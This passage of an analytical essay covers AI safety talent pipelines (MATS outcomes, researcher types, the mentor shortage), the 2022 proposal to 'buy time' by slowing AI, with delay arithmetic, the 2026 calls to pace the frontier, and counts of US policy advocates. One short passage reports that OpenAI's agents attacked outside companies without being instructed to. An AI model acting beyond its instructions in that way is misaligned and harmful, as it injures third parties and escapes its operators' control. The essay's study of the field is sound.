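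Only about 14% of the people who have taken BlueDot's courses now work full time in the field. But the courses are introductory, and many participants are still finding out whether the subject interests them, whereas MATS selects people with research skills who have already decided that it does. This difference in participants could explain most of the gap between BlueDot's 14% and MATS's 80%.

### From placement to counterfactual impact

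A programme with a low placement rate can add more people to the field than one with a high rate, as the invented numbers below show.

| | Participants | In the field afterwards | Would have entered anyway | Added by the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective fellowship | 100 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Introductory course | 100 | 14 | 2 | 12 |

A programme with $N$ participants adds $N(p_1 - p_0)$ people to the field, where $p_1$ is the share of participants who end up in the field and $p_0$ is the share who would have done so without the programme. Alumni pages report $p_1$, but nobody observes $p_0$, which is likely to be high for selective programmes.

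The table does not count the time gained when fellows who would have entered the field anyway start sooner. If the fellowship saves each of those 70 people six months, it adds 35 years of work. The ten extra people would add 100 years if each worked for ten years, but only 30 if dangerous systems arrived in three years. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly should therefore care a lot about whether a fellowship saves time.

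It also leaves out the people fellows displace, who may or may not find other useful work. Displacement matters more when jobs are scarce than when employers struggle to fill them.

In 2024, MATS tried to estimate its counterfactual impact by surveying alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who answered a question about their publications, 78% said that the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Another 10% said that MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Among alumni who had got past the first round of interviews for a job, only 8% said that MATS had made no contribution.

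The 78% is hard to interpret because "possibly" could mean a one in ten chance. Alumni may also underestimate what they would have achieved elsewhere in the same months, and those who gained little are less likely to answer a survey. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which might have taken a few weeks. The best evidence of a large effect concerns a few organisations. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If that's right, helping to create Apollo could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, since Apollo went on to hire other researchers.

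One former fellow would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Placement rates and counts of added researchers don't measure whether such a change was an improvement. A fellowship that turns a potential policy specialist into an average interpretability researcher has a counterfactual effect, but that effect may be bad.

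In a later survey, in 2025, MATS asked how the programme had helped and received 123 replies, mostly from recent fellows. Respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Better skills make fellows more productive wherever they work, while a CV or a reference mainly helps them get a job ahead of someone else. That matters a lot to the fellow, but it benefits the field only if it helps employers choose better. It probably does to some extent, because employers say they find it hard to judge candidates in any other way.

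MATS could get a better estimate by following the applicants it nearly accepted. In summer 2026, it put 63 people on a waiting list. If those who never got a place do almost as well over the next two years as the lowest-ranked fellows, the programme adds little for people near the cut-off. This comparison would not measure how much the programme helps the strongest fellows, who may account for most of the impact.

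### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

More researchers help only if organisations can use them, so MATS has also asked organisations whom they want to hire. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews were anonymous and lasted from 30 minutes to two hours. The results summarise what interviewees tended to agree on, but don't include how many held each view.

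They sorted people into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, develop new ideas about what could go wrong and how to prevent it, and link theory to experiments. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, are strong experimentalists who run a test, learn from the result and quickly design the next one, usually within an existing line of research. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or communicating results. Most MATS staff are Amplifiers.

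| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had more experiments waiting than people to run them. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's idea and wanted help testing it, so they had little use for a second person with a different idea. As they approached 20 staff, they began to need managers. Funders of independent research said they would rather support a few promising lines of work than a stream of speculative new ones. Academics were more interested in Connectors than the other groups were, but they still wanted Iterators most.

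MATS responded by favouring Iterators in selection. They are also the easiest to train, since someone with proven technical ability can do useful work after a few months with a problem and a mentor. Connectors may take years of reading and argument before they produce anything valuable, and it is hard to predict which of them will. One interviewee complained that the field had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

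A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for large companies. The team considered managers its most important hire and thought a shortage of them would probably limit its growth. One of the interviewers replied that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a new team might need one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators. By that reasoning, the manager could be worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary hires. The table therefore ranks types partly by how many an organisation wants, which differs from their marginal value. A researcher who could manage others well might do more good as an Amplifier even where employers want more Iterators.

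Another commenter thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because an organisation built around one research idea has little reason to hire someone who thinks the idea is wrong, even if the field badly needs that person. Kidd answered, in his interview with Haimes, that the Connectors who run research groups tell him they already have too many ideas and too few people to test them. They may be right, but people who run a group are likely to believe this about their own ideas.

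### The shortage of mentors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders for MATS. He found that organisations were now constrained by a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Some had money for more staff, but each senior person could guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffered. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, and MATS described the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

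Organisations therefore hired people who needed almost no supervision. Because a bad hire would take up senior staff's scarce time, they relied heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trusted, and less on a good publication record. Fellowships are useful to employers partly because mentors can watch someone work for months, though some employers said that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors but could not get internal approval for more posts. At the leading AI companies, jobs building safety measures into products mostly went to existing engineers, so a fellowship helped little.

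The 2024 study checked the common claim that the field lacked research leaders and found it true mainly of mid-sized organisations. The later interviews suggest that the problem had spread, although the two studies had different samples and neither counted vacancies. MATS chose the interviewees in both studies, and it has an interest in showing that the field needs training programmes. The finding about supervision isn't especially flattering to MATS, though, since it means that another hundred junior researchers might be hard to employ.

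MATS turned away most of the 275 people who applied to mentor in summer 2026, and Kidd said he had passed the names of at least a hundred good candidates to other programmes. Employers can still be short of mentors because they need people who will direct a junior colleague's work for years, whereas a MATS mentor takes on one or two people for ten weeks, with a research manager to help.

The number of trainees has grown greatly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish technical research programmes in 2026, but gives no basis for the figure. Kairos and Constellation's estimate is similar, at about 2,000. The number of different people must be somewhat smaller, because some take part in more than one programme. In Clay's data, 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship.

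If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed in the field, 1,600 people would need work. At one manager for every 5 to 10 researchers, they would need 160 to 320 managers. McAleese counted only 604 technical FTEs in the whole field in 2025, including junior staff. Kidd wrote in 2025 that the number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year. At that rate, a field of 604 would add about 150 posts in a year, and even a field of 3,000 would add only 750. Some fellows already have a university place or a job to return to, and the field may now be growing faster than Kidd thought. Unless these two factors make up the difference, many of the 2026 fellows will not find research jobs, and the 80% that MATS reports for earlier alumni is a poor guide to their chances.

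The value of one more trainee therefore depends on how soon they can work alone. Someone who could supervise others within two years would relieve the shortage, while someone who needs close guidance for three years would add to it. This supports Kidd's policy of choosing people who are nearly ready, as long as MATS does help them become mentors sooner. It also strengthens the case that people who could do research but are unlikely to lead it should do other work. The interviewees also reported needs outside research, including people with experience of how governments work and people to run growing organisations.

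### What automation does to the demand for researchers

AI agents can now do part of the work that employers wanted Iterators for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few OpenAI staff seemed comfortable using many agents, while most used them sparingly.

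eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an account of the company's September report, noted that staff had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that the AI completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that staff still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

Suppose, for example, that an experiment takes two days to choose and interpret and eight days to run. A senior researcher who did only the choosing and interpreting could handle five experiments in ten working days. Running them would take 40 days of work, enough to occupy four assistants. If agents ran the experiments and a person spent one day checking each, the five experiments would need only five days of checking, or half of one assistant's time. To complete more than five in the same period, the group would need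 to hire another person who can choose experiments well.

These numbers are made up, but employers described the same change in the 2025 interviews. They expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They also said that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted.

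The people making these forecasts have no obvious record of forecasting well. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs did not point in any consistent direction, and when a reader asked whether MATS had checked how its earlier findings held up, Teichman said it had not done so formally. Cheaper experiments might also make good judgement less important, since a group could try everything, though computing costs limit how far that can go. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but eWeek pointed out that they also had much more computing power, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

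Automation could make the shortage of senior people worse in the long run. Iterators learn which experiments are worth doing by running many of them, and if organisations stop hiring people to run experiments, fewer will get that practice. But a beginner with good AI agents can now run what used to be a year's worth of experiments in a month. Whether that teaches the same judgement probably depends on how much of the analysis they do themselves. A fellowship that pays for computing and provides a mentor may become more useful for learning this judgement, even if its graduates find fewer junior jobs.

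### Habryka's criticism and Kidd's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thinks MATS has been choosing the wrong people. In the comments on Kidd's 2025 essay, he said the typical participant had become worse over the last few rounds. He said half the participants could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence, and that they lost interest when he raised strategic questions. He acknowledged that they might be better machine learning researchers than earlier fellows but thought they contributed less to the field.

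His explanation was that a prestigious programme attracts people who want the prestige. They learn what the selectors look for, which makes the signals of a good candidate less reliable. The AI companies add to the pressure, because they have the most money and want people who can do machine learning. A falling acceptance rate doesn't answer this criticism, since the rate would also fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons.

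Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and programming scores had all risen consistently, and that the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He agreed that fellows now spent much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, but said this was good. MATS had repeatedly offered strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people took part. He said Connectors made up a smaller share of each round than before, although their number had probably grown because the rounds were larger.

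The selection data don't support either of them very well. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four rounds from summer 2024 to winter 2026. But the mentors changed over that time, and those who mainly want machine learning skill will give high ratings to people who have it. Higher programming scores are also weak evidence of quality, because they were only weakly related to the ratings.

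Habryka's figure of one half comes from his own conversations, and it's hard to reconcile with MATS's requirement that fellows write down the danger their project addresses. But someone can write a competent paragraph about a danger without having thought about it much, so he may still be right that interest in the subject has declined. MATS also screens applicants on how they think their work would reduce risk, which should keep out some people who only want a job in machine learning.

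Their disagreement is partly about when people need to understand the risk. If senior researchers choose the experiments, a junior colleague can do valuable work while knowing little about the risk, and can learn about it on the job. This was a reasonable case for Kidd's approach when employers had long lists of experiments and nobody to run them. The case gets weaker as AI agents run more of the experiments and researchers are left to choose them. To decide which experiment would make a disaster less likely, a researcher needs a view about how the disaster could happen.

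## The 2022 proposal to move safety researchers into buying time

If a few people produce most of the useful safety research, someone who tries it for a year and turns out to be average might do more good in another job. In late 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez proposed an alternative in a LessWrong essay. They called it buying time, by which they meant work to delay dangerous AI so that safety research has longer to succeed. Until a few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. Now they recommended that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers buy time, up from the 20% or so they thought were already doing it. For people who recruit and organise in the field, they recommended 20 to 40%, up from about 10%.

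The proposal assumed that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work. Most of its suggestions concerned AI companies rather than governments, and its authors said they knew much less about governance than about technical research.

### What counted as buying time

Much of the work Larsen and his co-authors had in mind was still research. One example was a project to test whether models were dangerous, led by Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. A company that got a frightening result might postpone a release, and if the result was convincing enough, its competitors might slow down too. Another example was turning theoretical worries into experiments, which they hoped would convince researchers who found the theory vague. Lauro Langosco's paper on goal misgeneralisation, for instance, showed how an AI system can appear to learn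 one goal while actually learning another. The proposal also included more outreach, such as conferences that bring rival companies together and conversations with the companies' staff about their specific doubts.

The idea was that if the companies' leaders worried more about the risk and had practical precautions to take, the companies would do less research on making AI more capable, publish less of it, and agree with competitors not to race.

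Buying time was such a broad category that people disagreed about how much of the alignment community was already doing it. One commenter estimated close to half, because safety staff at AI companies help persuade their employers not to release unsafe systems. By that estimate, the field had already reached the share that the proposal recommended.

### The reasons for the proposal

The first reason was that if one person's work postpones dangerous AI by a year, every alignment researcher gets another year to work.

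The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. If a test leads a company to stop just before releasing a very dangerous system, there will be more researchers than ever before, they will know more, and they can study nearly the same kind of system that they need to make safe. They may also have capable AI assistants, which the authors thought could plausibly make a year of research worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. Slowing AI down earlier, for example by publishing less, also gives researchers more time, but without the assistants or the knowledge of how dangerous systems will be built. A commenter pointed out that the two can conflict, because if the most careful companies slow down early, they may use up the lead that would have let them stop later.

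The third reason was comparative advantage. The authors thought many people were better suited to buying time than to alignment research, because the two require different skills.

| More useful for buying time | More useful for technical alignment research |
|---|---|
| General research ability and seeing connections between ideas | Abstract thinking |
| Strengthening and building on other people's ideas | Generating new ideas and making them formal |
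| Designing experiments and improving them after feedback | Concentrating on the hardest parts of the problem |
| Experience of typical machine learning research, and an understanding of the people who do it | Working well with very little structure or guidance |
| Communicating clearly | Staying comfortable while confused for a long time |

They considered knowledge of machine learning and of AI safety about equally useful for both.

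The left column roughly describes the people MATS later called Iterators, and the right column fits its Connectors. One commenter objected that the list for buying time was really a list for success in research, especially experimental research, and that it would be bad if the strongest experimenters left alignment, because somebody has to test the new ideas. The demand for Iterators that MATS found in 2024 supports this objection, because the essay proposed moving the people employers were short of. The conflict is only partial, though, since an Iterator who builds a test for dangerous abilities is both doing alignment research and buying time.

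The proposal also described two expected side benefits. Companies that took the risk seriously would accept more expensive safety measures and might move some of their own researchers into alignment.

### The heavy-tail argument

The comparative advantage argument relied on large differences between researchers. The authors thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They expected people to differ less in how well they could buy time. In their view, a median MATS fellow could write a paper like Langosco's or organise a good conference, but could not make a major conceptual advance. The fellow would therefore help most by giving the best researchers more time.

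Suppose that 15 of 300 researchers each produce 100 times as much as each of the other 285. The average output is then about six times that of an ordinary researcher. The field loses very little research when an ordinary researcher leaves, but a delay still gives it more time from the 15 best.

This works only if people can tell who the 15 are. Before anyone knows, each of the 300 has a 5% chance of being one of them, so each person's expected output is the average, and the inequality makes no difference to the decision. The authors thought that 6 to 12 months of trying was often enough to show whether someone had a reasonable chance of being among the best, but admitted that this was extremely hard to judge among the top 10% of junior researchers. So their advice applies mainly to people who have tried for a while and seen clear signs that they are not especially good at it. MATS's poor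 record at predicting mentors' ratings from applications is a reason not to decide any earlier.

### The 12-day calculation

One commenter turned the first reason into a formula. Suppose that $N$ equally productive researchers have $T$ years before dangerous AI arrives. One of them can do $T$ years of research in that time. A delay of $D$ years gives the whole field $ND$ more years of research, so buying time is the better choice if

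$$ND > T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D > \frac{T}{N}.$$

With 300 researchers, about the number McAleese estimated for 2022, and ten years left, $T/N$ is a thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days. Anyone who expects to delay dangerous AI by more than that over their career should switch. Even a 4% chance of delaying it by a year would be enough.

Another commenter doubted that delaying AI by 12 days would be easy. Perhaps 30,000 people were working to make AI more capable. If progress is proportional to their effort, each of them accounts for a 30,000th of ten years' progress, or about 0.12 days. Persuading one average AI developer to quit for good would delay AI by that much. A 12-day delay would require persuading 100 developers to quit, or doing something equally effective. The commenter concluded that a person would need to be about 100 times better at buying time than at safety research.

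One reply to this objection was that the 30,000 people advancing AI are irrelevant, because they make research and buying time equally hard. This is only partly right, because the 12-day threshold doesn't depend on how many people are advancing AI, but the chance of reaching it probably does. The commenter who raised the objection also noted that AI companies would welcome a cheap alignment technique, whereas slowing down goes against their interests.

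The result changes a lot with the assumptions. If a researcher produces a fraction $r$ of the average output, the required delay falls to $rT/N$. If $C$ people set the pace of AI, each accounts for $T/C$ years of progress. Dividing the first by the second gives the leverage a time-buyer needs, meaning how many average developers' work they must cancel out:

$$\text{leverage needed} = \frac{rT/N}{T/C} = \frac{rC}{N}.$$

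The number of years left drops out.

| Researcher's output | People who set the pace of AI | Delay needed | One developer's share | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30,000 | 12 days | 0.12 days | 100 |
| A tenth of average | 30,000 | 1.2 days | 0.12 days | 10 |
| Average | 3,000 | 12 days | 1.2 days | 10 |
| A tenth of average | 3,000 | 1.2 days | 1.2 days | 1 |

In the last row, a weak researcher breaks even by persuading one important developer to quit. The table assumes a weak researcher is no worse than others at buying time, which is doubtful because someone who understands alignment poorly may also explain it poorly.

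A leverage of 100 is also more plausible than it sounds for some kinds of work. A small team could build an evaluation that leads every large company to wait a month, which is two and a half times the 12 days required for one average researcher. For a team of ten, however, the threshold is about 120 days. If time near the end is worth 5 to 10 times as much as ordinary time, one person needs to gain only 1.2 to 2.4 days of it. But another commenter noted that good research ideas spread and help other researchers, so a year of work now may be worth more than a year added at the end.

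The formula also describes one person switching, but the proposal was to move a large part of the field. Of 300 alignment researchers, 60 would have been buying time in 2022 and 240 doing research. Moving another 90 would leave 150 doing research. If all were equally productive, those 150 would need 16 years to do what 240 could do in ten. To make up the difference, the 90 would have to delay dangerous AI by six years, or 24 days each. If each of the 90 had done only a tenth as much research as average, a total delay of under five months would be enough. The case for moving so many people therefore depends almost entirely on who moves.

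The essay gives its authors' rough estimate that each hour a researcher spent buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. They were still revising the estimate when they published the essay and did not show the calculation.

### Objections and replies

Larsen and his co-authors agreed that clumsy outreach could do harm. They wanted it done by cautious people who understood the technical arguments, got on well with those who disagreed, and had advisers who knew the companies. They thought experiments needed little more than technical skill.

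Oliver Habryka considered buying time one of the best things he could do, but he thought much more could go wrong than clumsiness. He expected people who spent their time on persuasion to exaggerate and to lose the habit of thinking honestly about the problem. Telling people how powerful AI will be can also make them want to build it. He thought talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly made AI arrive sooner. He guessed that some people around the 70th percentile of talent should work harder on buying time, but the idea of 10,000 people doing so terrified him. Another commenter replied that the essay recommended little of the persuasion Habryka was worried about and had warned about the risks. Still, the 12-day threshold is irrelevant if the average person working to buy time makes things worse.

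One objection to the proposal was that a slowdown might affect only the more careful companies, allowing a reckless competitor to build AGI first. Larsen called this the strongest argument against buying time. He and his co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful developers, and noted that outside audits could later apply to newcomers too. They also thought that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they would accept a somewhat higher risk that the wrong company won in return for more time to find a solution.

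The authors hoped that shared concern and greater trust would weaken the race between AI companies, though people often object that racing companies won't slow down whatever anyone tells them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, later explained when a race could weaken. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its competitor to race has a good reason to race too. But if the competitor is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which few governments would accept in order to win. Persuading each side that the other will go slowly could then be enough to prevent a race, unless one of them doesn't believe in the danger.

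One commenter responded to the heavy-tail argument that time-buying might in some cases be even more heavy-tailed than research, because it depends on influence, and influential people find it easier to gain more. The authors conceded that designing good evaluations might be more heavy-tailed than running routine interpretability experiments. If influence is very unequal, a median researcher who switches to time-buying achieves little, even though they give up little research to do it.

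### From a forum essay to the AI companies

By 2026, the leaders of the AI companies were making some of the same arguments. On 28 July, company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people's ability to control it. It said that the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The Decoder pointed out that the statement asked for a way to slow AI development but did not call for anyone to use it yet.

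*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from that day, lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Several chief scientists signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to slow down together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

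That month, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the 2022 argument that time near the end is worth the most, but it implies that slowing AI down in 2022 would have helped much less.

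In November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but again rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposals. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and there would be limits on how fast AI advances across the industry.

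Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and postponed training its next model from November to January. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei suggested for the law, would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because companies could continue their research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

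Gould and Bostock stressed that 126 days falls far short of the year or two Amodei wanted. But it is a lot compared with one person's research. With 2,000 safety researchers and three years left, one researcher's remaining work equals about half a day of work by all 2,000, so 126 days would be worth as much as three years of work by 230 average researchers.

Others wanted far more than the plan offered. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought that making the risk very small would take many years and probably a deal with China. Carlsmith supports significant effort to restrain AI development, but he disagrees with those who want the safety community to give up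 almost all technical work to push for restraint. Even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, somebody has to learn how to make those systems safe.

### Who turned out to be suited to it

The July statement is weak evidence for moving researchers out of research. Signing takes a few minutes, and most signatories who gave a job title were engineers or researchers who kept their jobs. They included Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, MATS's examples of Iterators. Their support was useful partly because they were good at technical work and their employers wanted to keep them. An average researcher who had left the field in 2022 to organise conferences would have had less of this influence.

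Amodei's six-week delay is well over the 12-day threshold, although AI as a whole will be delayed by less than six weeks if other companies don't wait. But he could order the delay because he runs the company, and very few people can get a job like that. He also acknowledges that a leading AI company speeds up the whole field. For anyone who joined Anthropic to gain influence, the net effect is the weeks their work has gained minus any time it has lost by speeding up AI, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

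It is also unclear how much outreach contributed to Amodei's change of mind. He gives two reasons: AI had started to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies without being told to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure of the attacks to 21 July, a week before the employees' statement. Years of argument may have prepared people to take the incident seriously, but none of these sources measures that.

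Evaluators have a stronger claim to have helped. Amodei linked to METR's investigation of the incident and named METR as the sort of group that should work inside AI companies. Barnes's project was one of the essay's main examples in 2022. Embedded evaluators would need most of the skills in the left column of the table, and would also have to get on with the people they are checking. That looks like a good reason for an Iterator who would otherwise do routine experiments to switch to evaluation. But testers would need a law giving them the power to block a model, and getting one passed is a job for professional advocates, whose skills appear in neither column.

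## The 2025 count of AI policy researchers and advocates in the United States

In 2025, the United States had about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate for AI safety rules, according to an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington. He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates, and argued that advocates should be the majority. He published the estimate that spring in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts.

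### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe used the websites of organisations he knew from three years in the field, with some help from LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as research staff, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocacy staff. He classed managers by what their staff did and divided support staff according to how much research and advocacy each organisation did. He counted some people who seemed to work only partly on AI as half.

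He left out government employees, most students, professors with no tie to a policy institute, technical researchers, field-builders, and anyone who wanted to leave AI entirely to the companies. He also left out CAIP's ten staff, because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI. These choices affect the ratio of researchers to advocates less than one might expect. Counting everyone at CAIP as an advocate would lower it to 3.1, and counting Epoch's staff as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Adding the 64 researchers he mentioned at three British organisations would bring it to 4.8.

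Job titles are a cruder measure, since a policy analyst may spend a lot of time briefing congressional staff. Green-Lowe adjusted for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals. The ratio of research to advocacy then falls to about 2.8. If researchers are half as effective, they would have to spend nearly half their time on advocacy for the two to be equal, which seems unlikely.

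Outsiders can't check the details, because Green-Lowe did not publish the list. Some of the organisations prefer a low profile, so he offered to show it only to people he trusted who had a specific question. He also had an interest in the result, since the series opened by asking for donations to CAIP. But the share of advocates was similar in McAleese's separate count. Advocacy groups had about one in six of his non-technical FTEs worldwide, and advocates make up 22% of Green-Lowe's American total. Nobody seems to have repeated Green-Lowe's count since, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* still used the 3.6 figure in mid-2026.

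### The end of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP wanted Congress to require licences for the most powerful AI systems, with independent auditors to evaluate them. In two years, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

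Open Philanthropy had told CAIP that it respected the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. Open Philanthropy also said it had little money for lobbying groups, which get less favourable tax treatment than ordinary charities. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, thought CAIP was doing good work but had found better uses for its donors' money.

A former employee who wrote about the closure blamed both CAIP and the funders. They said CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that disagreements about strategy helped drive out two of the founding team. They also thought funders held advocacy to an unreasonably high standard, and guessed that it received about 2.5% of AI safety spending. Green-Lowe's explanation was that most grantmakers had been researchers themselves.

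Both explanations could be right, and CAIP's record isn't enough to judge how good CAIP was. The former employee said they didn't really know how much impact it had had.

### Carpenters and surveyors

Green-Lowe's case for more advocates starts from the premise that a support worker's value grows with the number of people they support. In a building crew of 1,000, for example, one person should survey the land, because everyone else then builds more efficiently. In a crew of two, neither should survey full time, because only one carpenter would benefit.

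He considered advocates the carpenters of AI policy. Lawmakers and regulators can change what AI companies do, advocates can persuade them to, and people who draft bills give the advocates something to ask for. Papers that comment on a proposal are a step further from changing what companies do, and papers on general theory are further still. He thought most AI governance research was very abstract, and that perhaps 10 or 20% of the field should be drafting bills.

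The argument is easy to write down. Let there be $A$ advocates and $R$ researchers, with $A + R = N$, and suppose that each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction $m$. Then

$$V = A(1 + mR) = A\bigl(1 + m(N - A)\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1 + mN - 2mA = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{N + 1/m}{2}.$$

At least half of the people should therefore be advocates, and all of them should be if $1/m$ is larger than $N$. The table applies this to Green-Lowe's total of about 258 people.

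| Each researcher makes advocates more effective by | Best number of advocates | Best number of researchers | Output of the 2025 division compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 258 | 0 | 26% |
| 1% | 179 | 79 | 53% |
| 10% | 134 | 124 | 66% |

Advocates should still make up at least half of the total even if the hundredth researcher is less useful than the first.

Green-Lowe went further and supposed that one more good advocate might be worth ten more good researchers. In the formula, an extra advocate adds $1 + mR$ and an extra researcher adds $mA$. For the advocate to add ten times as much in 2025, $m$ would have to be about 0.28%. All 200 researchers would then have made advocates only 57% more effective, and everyone should switch to advocacy, including the people who draft bills. Green-Lowe doesn't want that, and he could avoid it by saying that the first few drafters help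 far more than the rest, which is probably what he thinks.

### When researchers should be the majority

The formula favors advocates because it assumes that twice as many advocates achieve twice as much and that research matters only if an advocate uses it.

Green-Lowe thinks the first assumption roughly holds until the field is saturated. But only so many members of Congress have much influence over AI, and the fifth group to visit an office may add little. A formula with diminishing returns to both kinds of work is

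$$V = A^a R^b,$$

where a smaller exponent means that returns diminish faster. Moving one person from research to advocacy gains about $aV/A$ and loses about $bV/R$. The best division makes these equal, so

$$\frac{A}{R} = \frac{a}{b}.$$

Researchers should be the majority whenever $b$ is larger than $a$. The 2025 split between researchers and advocates would be right if, for example, $a$ were 0.2 and $b$ about 0.73. With those values, doubling the number of advocates would raise output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers would raise it by about 65%.

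It's unclear whether advocacy is that close to saturation. CAIP's ten staff averaged about 20 meetings each a year. At that rate, 56 advocates could hold about 1,100 a year, or two for each of the 535 members of Congress. That seems low, especially as Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 (working on all sorts of issues). But Green-Lowe guessed that an average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and two meetings could easily fill that time. Some funders worry that advocacy groups compete for it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues instead that overlap between groups is useful, because politicians rarely change their minds until they've heard the same thing several times from independent people. If that's right, returns to advocacy diminish slowly and $a$ is well above 0.2.

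The first formula also implies that advocates can achieve something without research by using existing ideas, while the second implies that they achieve nothing. The first fits a law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, since lawyers already know how to write one and CAIP met congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing laws didn't cover these employees. The second fits an international agreement to limit AI training, because advocates have no credible agreement to propose until somebody works out how each country could check what the others' data centres are doing. Green-Lowe listed eleven policies that researchers had suggested but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to politicians, which is some evidence that the first formula fits much of the field.

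The other assumption fails when companies or agencies use research directly. A company can adopt a better test for dangerous abilities, and an agency can write it into a standard, without any lobbyist. Green-Lowe himself put people who write industry standards close to the goal. Suppose a researcher directly achieves $d$ times what an advocate would achieve with no research to draw on. Then

$$V = A(1 + mR) + dR, \qquad A = \frac{N + (1 - d)/m}{2},$$

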